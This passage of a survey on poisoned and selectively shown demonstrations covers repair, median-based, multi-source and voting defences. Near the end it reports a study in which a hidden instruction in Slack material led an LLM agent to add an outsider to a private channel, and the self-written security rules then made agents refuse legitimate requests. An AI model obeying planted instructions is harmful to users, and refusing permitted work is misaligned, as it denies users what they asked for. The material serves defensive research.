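A demonstration may stand out because it is hostile or because it shows a better way to do the task. It may also be bad only in places. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) addresses both problems by cutting each trajectory into two or three equal parts and judging each part separately. This requires some trajectories that are known to be clean.

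For each part, the method calculates how much its states and actions overlap with clean behaviour, and the Fréchet distance, which is how far apart two paths get when one follows both in order. A classifier trained on 400 labelled trajectories then accepts or rejects the part. It mostly rejects parts with almost no overlap or a large distance. A second check reverses the rejection if the part earned nearly as much reward as clean behaviour, so that unfamiliar but successful behaviour can be accepted. The learner trains a separate policy on each set of accepted parts and joins these policies when it performs the task.

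Dasgupta tested this on LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated attacker altered 30, 60 or 90 per cent of 1,000 trajectories, and 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the actions in each of those. It changed either a block of consecutive actions or selected steps that especially affected the reward. The table shows some of the results with trajectories cut in half.

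| Trajectories altered | Actions altered in each | Where | Halves kept | Reward before repair | Reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | End | Both | 269 | 269 |
| 60% | 30% | End | First | 144 | 277 |
| 90% | 60% | End | First | −49 | 262 |
| 90% | 30% | Start | Neither | −478 | 269 |
| 90% | 90% | Selected steps | Neither | −338 | 269 |

Altering 30 per cent of the trajectories did almost no damage, even without repair. Larger attacks usually ruined the learner's performance, and the repair restored it every time. When an attack altered the start of a trajectory, no part of that trajectory was worth keeping, because early mistakes put the spacecraft off course for the rest of the flight.

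The learner's scores seem to come mostly from the clean trajectories. In 12 of the 18 tests with larger attacks, the method rejected both halves, and the learner scored exactly 268.76 each time. The identical scores suggest that it learned from the clean trajectories alone. In the other six tests, the method kept one half and the learner scored 270 on average, so the halves it kept added almost nothing to the score.

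The classifier was right only 69 to 75 per cent of the time, though it accepted hostile trajectories in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Unlike the weighting method, this method doesn't need an honest majority, but it needs clean examples and the reward function. Dasgupta expects attackers to design trajectories that get past the classifier. A few wrong moves at crucial moments might be enough, because the reward check can only restore parts the classifier rejected, not remove parts it accepted.

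### When every demonstration is true

These methods can detect very little when a demonstrator hides its failures. Suppose a demonstrator runs a technique ten times, succeeds in seven runs, and shows the learner only five of the successes. The learner wants to estimate how often the technique works, and initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If it saw every run, Bayes' rule would give an estimate of (successes + 1) / (runs + 2).

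A naive learner treats the five runs as a representative sample and estimates a success rate of 6/7, or about 0.86. A second learner knows that it is seeing the best five of ten runs, so it can conclude only that at least five succeeded. Under its starting assumption, every total from five to ten is equally likely, so it expects 7.5 successes and estimates 8.5/12, or about 0.71. A third learner assumes that every hidden run failed and estimates 6/12, or 0.5.

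| What the learner assumes | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| There were only five runs | 5 of 5 | 0.86 |
| These are the best five of ten | Between 5 and 10 of 10 | 0.71 |
| The other five all failed | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| Nothing, because it has seen all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.67 |

The second learner comes closest to the estimate it would make with full information, but this is partly luck, because its estimate would be 0.71 whether five of the runs had succeeded or all ten. The third learner underestimates this demonstrator, but this gives the demonstrator a reason to show all seven successes, which would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.67.

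### Why silence can count against the demonstrator

A learner can arrive at the third learner's assumption by thinking about what demonstrators would do. Suppose they can show as many runs as they like, and the learner at first estimates 0.71 for anyone who shows five successes. A demonstrator with eight successes would do better by showing all eight, since that gives an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75, and one with nine or ten would also do better by showing them all. Only demonstrators with five, six or seven successes would still show five, so the learner should lower its estimate for that group to 0.58. The demonstrator with seven then does better by showing all seven, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 0.54. At that point the one with six does better by showing all six. Only a demonstrator with exactly five successes still shows five, and the estimate for it is 0.50.

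Economists call this unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. If the seller says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty. The argument works even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyers again. But it requires that the seller can't lie, that buyers can check the claim at no cost, that they know the seller knows what is in the box, and that they think through the seller's motives.

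*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but not falsify them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing and assumes the worst about it, the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom points out that this condition is strong, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

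In a second version, the buyer can take in only k pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst of these. The second learner is in the same position as this buyer. If it can watch only five runs, it can't tell a demonstrator with ten successes from one with five. The buyer's assumption doesn't help much here, because if all five runs shown are successes, the remaining runs could be either successes or failures without being better than those shown.

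### When the number of runs is unknown

Milgrom mentions the case in which N is random and the buyer can't verify it, but doesn't explore it. Suppose instead that half of the demonstrators in the example have made five runs and half have made ten, and the learner can't tell which is which. A demonstrator that succeeded in all five of its runs then looks the same as one that made ten and is hiding five.

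Unravelling stops early if the learner can't tell whether a demonstrator made five runs or ten. Demonstrators with eight or more successes in ten runs still show all their successes, but those with five, six or seven do best by showing five and passing for someone who made only five runs. A learner that understands this estimates a success rate of 0.69 whenever it sees five successes and nothing else.

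| Demonstrator's full record | Estimate if the learner saw it all | Estimate after seeing five successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The demonstrator with seven successes and three failures now gains slightly by hiding all its failures and two of its successes. The learner's estimate is right on average across everyone who shows five successes, so in that sense it isn't fooled. But it can't tell these demonstrators apart, and the one with a short, perfect record loses the most. Gao found the same pattern in a more general model. A copier that trains on a trimmed reasoning trace has a similar problem.

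Financial economists have studied a related case, in which investors can't be sure how much a manager knows. In a model by Hyun Song Shin, described in Duke University's lecture slides *Modeling skepticism* (2025), the manager discloses all the good news and suppresses the bad. Investors then discount even what the manager discloses. Shin's *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003) predicts that a share's returns will vary more after a poor disclosed result than after a good one, presumably because more remains undisclosed. By the same logic, a learner should be less certain about a demonstrator that shows it little.

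### When selection helps the learner

Selective demonstration doesn't always hurt a learner that knows about it. Suppose each run's score equals the technique's quality plus random noise, and the demonstrator shows only the best of ten runs. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best score is on average 1.54 above the technique's true quality. A naive learner would overestimate the quality by that much, but an informed one can subtract it. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59, so the best of ten is a better guide than one run picked at random.

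Picking the best of ten runs makes the result noisier when the noise follows an exponential distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. The best score then has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a random run. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the effect of selection depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. Selection reduces the noise when they become rare quickly, as with normal noise, because the best scores cluster together, but increases it when they become rare slowly.

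The learner may not need to see how many runs the demonstrator made. In one version of the model, the demonstrator secretly chooses the number of runs, and the learner works it out from the cost of each run. If runs cost little enough and extreme values are rare enough, the learner does better with a single selected result than with any number of random ones, after accounting for the cost of examining them. Unlike in the example with five or ten runs, every demonstrator here has the same known costs, so the learner can predict how many runs each will make.

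People may not correct for selection so well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which one participant played a researcher who could manipulate a sample and another played the evaluator. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always gained from the chance to manipulate, although in theory it should sometimes have hurt them. This suggests that the evaluators didn't discount the results enough.

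### Judging the demonstrator and the lesson together

These calculations assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator is trying to do. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a learner that has to work this out while it learns. An informant gives an object a label ℓ. The learner wants to know the true label s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k) and whether the informant is trying to help (h):

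P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) · P(s) · P(k) · P(h)

A knowledgeable informant believes the true label, and an ignorant one believes a label picked at random. A helpful informant chooses the label most likely to make the learner share its belief, and an unhelpful one tries to keep the learner from sharing it. If the learner already knows what an object is called, it can use the informant's answer to judge the informant.

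In a simplified version, there are four possible labels. The learner starts out 60 per cent confident that the informant is knowledgeable and 60 per cent confident that the informant is helpful. Helpful informants always say what they believe, and unhelpful ones always pick one of the other labels. The informant then labels one familiar object.

| Informant's answer | Informant is knowledgeable | Informant is helpful | Next label will be right |
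|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 60% | 46% |
| Right | 78% | 91% | 84% |
| Wrong | 44% | 33% | 14% |

After one wrong answer, the learner expects the next label to be right less than 25 per cent of the time, which is the accuracy of a random guess. An informant that reliably misleads is therefore useful to a learner that knows it is being misled. One example is the teacher whose interests always opposed the learner's in the experiments by Borsa and colleagues.

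Shafto and colleagues compared their full model's predictions with four-year-olds' choices in four earlier studies and found a strong correlation (0.82). They set some of the starting beliefs by hand for two of the studies, which makes the fit a little less impressive. In one of those two studies, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. Four-year-olds always followed its advice at first. After an adult warned them that the puppet always lied, they chose the other cup 77 per cent of the time. Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet, which the model can explain if they start with a much stronger belief that people are helpful.

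Like the children, the model also trusts informants that agree with one another, because ignorant informants would rarely choose the same wrong label by chance. This reasoning holds only if the informants aren't working together, and the method of Hussein and colleagues has the same weakness.

The same reasoning can help with the ten runs. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the demonstrator picked five runs at random and a 40 per cent chance that it picked the best five. A random choice would produce five successes one time in six, while choosing the best would do so six times in 11. Seeing five successes should therefore raise the learner's suspicion of selection from 40 to 69 per cent and lead it to estimate the success rate at 0.76. If the demonstrator included one failure to look honest, the learner's suspicion would fall to 27 per cent, but its estimate would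 also fall, to 0.63, so a demonstrator that wants a high estimate would still do better to show only successes.

Shafto and colleagues consider only informants that always try to mislead by giving bad labels. They do not cover informants that tell the truth in order to deceive, which they leave to future work. In the simplified version, a manipulator could raise the learner's confidence in its next label from 46 to 84 per cent by giving one right answer, and then lie about something more important.

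Full disclosure would not expose the traveller in the two-route example either, because its trips on the long route were real. If the learner had clean records of trips on the short route, *Divide and Repair* would probably reject the traveller's trips, since they look different and earn less. But a learner with those records would have little need to copy the traveller. Without them, it could suspect a trick only if it realised that the traveller gains when the short route stays empty. A single trip of its own on the short route would show the learner that this route is better, since it earns at least 7 there and 6 on the long route.

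## Which training designs limit the damage?

A developer who doesn't know which demonstrator is misleading a learner can still choose a training method that limits any one demonstrator's influence. As discussed above, learners with no swap regret limit what a patient player can gain from them, and strategyproof rules remove the reward for misreporting preferences. Other designs protect learners that copy demonstrations or train on stored records.

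### Taking the median instead of the average

Behaviour cloning minimises an average loss, which a few extreme values can shift a long way. Median-of-means, a standard statistical remedy, splits the data into blocks at random, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Suppose corrupted records push two of nine block averages to 20 while the other seven stay close to 1. The mean of the nine is then about 5.2, but the median is still about 1, and would stay there even if the two corrupted averages were larger.

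Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, apply this idea to imitation and call the result Robust Behaviour Cloning. A policy's loss on block j, which contains b records, is

ℓⱼ(π) = −(1/b) Σ log π(a | s)

The method then solves

min over π, max over π′, of the median over j of [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)]

The learner looks for a policy π that no rival policy π′ can beat by much on the median block. In practice, it reshuffles the records at every step, finds the block with the median difference, and uses that block to update both policies.

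If a share ε of the records is corrupted, each block may contain at most 1/(3ε) records, so that the corrupted ones reach no more than a third of the blocks. For example, if 90 of 900 records are corrupted, blocks of three give 300 blocks, of which at least 210 are clean. No block size satisfies this rule once more than a third of the records are corrupted, because a block must contain at least one record, yet the theorem is meant to cover any ε below one half.

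The guarantee concerns the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's. Leaving out constants, this is at most

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ

Here N is the number of records, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ sets how likely the guarantee is to fail. The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second term, τ, is the value of the objective when training stops. More data doesn't remove the part of τ that is proportional to ε.

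Liu, Tang and colleagues tested Robust Behaviour Cloning on four simulated robots that had to hop, walk or run. They took 60,000 records from an expert and replaced the actions in up to 20 per cent of them with extreme or random values. On the corrupted data, the robust method scored nearly as well as ordinary cloning did on clean data, while ordinary cloning did far worse. With 15 per cent of the records corrupted, ordinary cloning didn't reach the expert's level even with 80,000 records. The robust method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary cloning on clean data to reach 95 per cent of the expert's score. It needs no trusted examples, unlike methods that weight demonstrations by their similarity to reference trajectories, such as *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025).

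These tests were fairly easy in one respect, because random actions don't push the learner towards any particular policy. The method would probably not stop Kalra and colleagues' Car Racing backdoor. Their poisoned images showed the expert's real actions, so blocks containing them would have ordinary losses.

It also fails when one hostile demonstrator supplies a large share of the data, even if less than half. If 40 per cent of the records are hostile, shuffling all the records into blocks of three puts at least one hostile record in about 78 per cent of the blocks.

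Honest demonstrators who differ widely cause another problem, since the guarantee assumes that all the clean records come from a single expert policy. Suppose five honest blocks average 1 and four average 10. The median is 1, but an attacker who corrupts one of the blocks averaging 1 can move the median to 10.

### Counting sources instead of records

Shuffling the records discards useful information about who supplied them. Suppose a technique works 60 per cent of the time and ten demonstrators each report the same number of runs, but one reports only successes. If the learner pools the reports, it estimates a success rate of about 64 per cent, however many runs each report contains. If it keeps them separate, nine averages cluster around 60 per cent and the tenth stands out at 100 per cent.

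The dishonest demonstrator could claim a figure closer to 60 per cent. But honest averages typically vary by about 5 percentage points when each covers 100 runs, and by only 0.5 points when each covers 10,000, so a lie has to be smaller to go unnoticed when reports cover more runs.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, a learner that keeps them separate can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance, provided each source supplies enough data. A learner that merges the sources first can't do this, even with unlimited data and a robust training method. Adding more sources doesn't make up for having too little data from each.

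Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all sources supply the same amount of data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, allow for one that supplies far more than the rest. Suppose there are ten sources, at most one of them bad. The largest supplies 10,000 records, the second largest 5,000, and the other eight 100 each. The method counts the two largest as if they had supplied only 100 each. It then computes a confidence interval around each source's average, finds the largest group of intervals that share a value, and averages the sources those intervals belong to.

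A demonstrator therefore can't gain influence by flooding the learner with data. But if the source with 10,000 records is honest, most of its data goes to waste. Chen and colleagues prove that some waste of this kind is unavoidable. When m sources supply n records each, the error is at most about

(σ/√n) · (1/√m + α)

where σ is the noise in a single record and α is the share of bad sources. The whole expression shrinks as n grows, so the damage from bad sources shrinks too. The method tolerates any share below one half, even if the bad sources collude. When agents are still exploring and reporting back, the guarantee requires that no more than about a third of them are bad.

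Honest sources may also differ, for example because they work in different conditions. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) allows for small differences between them. Larger differences are a more serious obstacle. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao showing that when sources encounter different kinds of cases, a learner can still find a reliable rule for each source, but not a single rule that is reliable for all of them.

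Keeping sources separate also helps only if they really are different sources. One demonstrator with six accounts can look like six sources. And if every driver who knows about the short route wants to keep it clear, asking more of them won't help.

### Policies that vote

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from stored records of states, actions and rewards without trying anything itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, describe a way to calculate how many poisoned trajectories such an agent can tolerate. It works in three steps:

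1. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 partitions. The formula uses only the trajectory itself, so changing one trajectory can't move any of the others.
2. The developer trains a separate policy on each partition.
3. In each state, the 50 policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects one partition, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading action to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. K such changes therefore can't alter the agent's action if the lead exceeds 2K. Suppose 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate. The lead is 20, so the agent will still brake after any nine changes, but ten could produce a tie. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another.

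Wu and colleagues tested this on two Atari games and a driving simulator. The table shows results for 50 policies trained with a standard algorithm.

| Environment | Changes tolerated in an average state | Score of a single policy | Score of the voting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The difference in Breakout is uncertain because the single policy's scores varied enormously. In another version, the agent adds up votes from the last few states. This helped in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep going forward. But with votes from four states, the score fell to 15 in Breakout and 13 in Highway, where the right action changes often.

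The Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, and even in the safest states the agent could tolerate changes to only about 0.02 per cent of them. With fifty policies, the agent can never tolerate more than about 25 changes, however large the dataset is. Using more policies would raise that limit, but each would have less data to learn from. A hostile demonstrator who contributes hundreds of trajectories would easily exceed the limit, unless the developer put everything from one demonstrator into the same partition.

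The vote also guarantees only that poisoning won't change an action, not that the action is a good one. Wu and colleagues can calculate a minimum total reward by tracing every course the game could take after poisoning, but only over short stretches of play and in environments without randomness.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both restrictions. They use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. If J is a policy's expected reward, then

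J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−c) · [J(clean) − bδ]

Here b is the highest possible reward, and c and δ measure how much an attack of a given size could change the outcome of training. If δ is negligible and c is 0.69, the poisoned policy keeps at least half of the clean policy's reward.

In Freeway, this method could guarantee half of the reward with 7.17 per cent of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. The newer study used only 976 Freeway trajectories, and 0.008 per cent of those would be less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's figure must refer to its own, much larger dataset. The difference is less dramatic when measured in poisoned trajectories, with limits of about 70 for the newer method and 10 for COPA.

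Training with more noise protects policies better but makes them play worse. In Breakout, policies trained without noise scored 385. Those trained with the least noise scored 367 and tolerated changes to 3.2 trajectories in an average state, while those trained with the most noise scored 268 and tolerated changes to 16.9 trajectories.

### What the records can't settle

Some damage is unavoidable for any agent that learns only from records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* by considering an attacker that targets whatever the dataset covers least. Suppose 10,000 records cover 100 combinations of state and action. At least one combination has no more than 100 records, so an attacker who can change 1 per cent of the dataset can change every record the learner has of that combination.

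In general, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to d · H · ε, where d is the number of features that describe the problem, H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of corrupted records. Once d reaches 1/ε, no method can guarantee a useful result. This holds even if the attacker changes only rewards.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether imitation learning has the same limit. The guarantee for Robust Behaviour Cloning doesn't get worse as d grows, but it measures the learner's mistakes only in states the expert visits.

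Later work has mostly extended these results to more realistic problems. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, cover more flexible models, with a loss from corruption that matches the known minimum in the linear case. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) does something similar for agents that learn a model of their environment. It finds that, for a fixed total amount of corruption, the unavoidable loss shrinks as the number of trajectories and their coverage grow. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, show that when only a few of a problem's many features matter, a learner can still find a nearly optimal policy, even if the records cover little beyond what a good policy would do.

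Ye and Yang's method requires an estimate of how much corruption to expect, and Zhang and colleagues show why this can be necessary. Suppose a learner has 50 records of action A, all successes, and 950 records of action B, half of them successes. If the records are clean, A is better. But an attacker who could change 5 per cent of the dataset could have rewritten all 50 records of A, which may in fact never succeed. The learner would lose an average of half a success per attempt by trusting false records and choosing A, or by distrusting true records and choosing B. Further analysis of the dataset can't show whether the records of A are true, but trying A a few times would.

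### Testing what was copied

The misled learner in the two-route example can find out which route pays more in the same way. Suppose it has watched the demonstrator take the long route for three rounds and then has ten rounds of its own. In the first, it takes the long route and earns 6. In the second, it tries the short route and earns 7, even though the demonstrator is there too, so it keeps taking the short route.

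The demonstrator now earns 18 while being watched, 10 in the next round and 7 in each of the last nine, for a total of 91. It would have earned 100 by being honest, so deception now leaves it worse off. The learner doesn't have to run this test every time, because a demonstrator does better by being honest if it thinks the probability of a test is above two thirds.

A trial protects the learner even when every trip it saw was real, which methods based on medians or votes can't guarantee. But the learner needs its own reward signal, which a behaviour clone doesn't have, and the resources to run the trial.

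Suppose the learner thinks the short route may be blocked, in which case trying it would earn 0 points instead of 6. If the route is open, the learner gains 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds, so the trial is worthwhile if the learner thinks the route is at least 40 per cent likely to be open. If the danger is an accident that would lose the learner 1,000 points, the route would have to be more than 99 per cent likely to be safe. Zhang and colleagues give medical diagnosis and driving as cases where experiments put lives at risk, which is why developers train on records instead. A simulator can help only if it reproduces whatever the demonstrator is hiding.

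Noise also increases the number of trials a learner needs. If the reward for the short route varied from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 4, the learner would need about 64 trips to measure an advantage of 1 with reasonable confidence, but it has only nine rounds left. A manipulator might also spoil the test, as the rival firm did when it matched a learner's experiments with its own.

### Practising without the expert

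A developer can also remove the expert at random during training, as Bhoopchand and colleagues did. This teaches the learner to remember what the expert showed it, but not to question whether it was right. Their agent still kept repeating wrong behavior it had copied.

Time spent alone would protect a learner better if some of the experts in training were wrong, because the learner would then earn more by checking what it learned from them. The learner would also have to explore, which some of the copiers that Keßler and colleagues simulated hardly did.

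Developers can also test a learner by removing the expert. If the learner then does worse than a similar one that never had an expert, it has probably learned a bad lesson or missed the chance to learn a better one.

### When a defence learns the wrong lesson

Some defences also learn, so an attacker can try to teach them something harmful. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested this on SED, a system that writes security rules for a language-model agent. After each task, one model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, a model writes a rule to prevent a repeat, and SED applies that rule in later tasks.

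In a simulated Slack workspace, the agent read material containing the attacker's hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified this as harmful. But the resulting rule was often too broad and treated adding people as dangerous even when the user had asked for it.

Before the attack, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people across ten runs. After a single attack, it completed 18. It wrongly refused at least one request in every run, while unrelated tasks were unaffected. SED still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials, so a developer who tested only its security would have found nothing wrong. Later harmless tasks weakened the effect, but the success rate recovered only to about 60 to 65 per cent.

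This attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 did not, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. More direct attacks on SED also failed. In ten attempts, forged evidence never got the judge to label a harmless episode as harmful. However, the judge sometimes made this mistake without an attacker, for example when a user asked the agent to add a colleague. Such errors can also lead to unnecessary rules.

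Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. One gives the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack, so that it can distinguish the two. The other automatically tests each new rule against eight invented legitimate requests and checks whether the rule mentions who asked for the action. If the rule is too broad, the model gets up to two chances to narrow it. The table shows the share of legitimate requests that agents completed after the attack, from a separate set of runs.

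| Remedy | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| Similar legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Automatic check | 88% | 60% |

Neither remedy weakened protection against the original attack, and neither was clearly better. Some refusals continued even when the rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously. The study covers one defence and mainly one kind of request, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

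### The designs compared

| Design | Assumption | Protection | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Behaviour Cloning | The clean records come from one expert policy | Near-expert scores with up to 20% of actions corrupted at random | 2.4 to 4.2 times the training time | One hostile demonstrator supplies much of the data, or honest ones differ widely |
| Keeping sources separate | Fewer than half of the sources are bad, and the honest ones are similar | Damage shrinks as each source supplies more data | Wastes data from large honest sources | One demonstrator poses as several |
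| Policies that vote (COPA) | The attacker changes only a few trajectories | The action in a given state stays the same | Each policy has less data | Changes exceed about half the number of policies |
| Noise during training | The size of the attack has a known limit | A minimum expected reward | Lower scores on clean data | The minimum may be only half of the clean reward |
| Testing against one's own reward | The learner can measure rewards and afford trials | Exposes false lessons even when every demonstration is real | Losses during trials | Trials are dangerous, noisy or open to interference |
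| Removing the expert at times | The learner explores when alone | Less dependence on the expert's presence | Less time with a useful expert | The learner keeps repeating a false lesson |
| Checking new security rules | The invented requests resemble real ones | Fewer wrongful refusals | Extra model calls for each rule | The agent applies a correct rule too cautiously |
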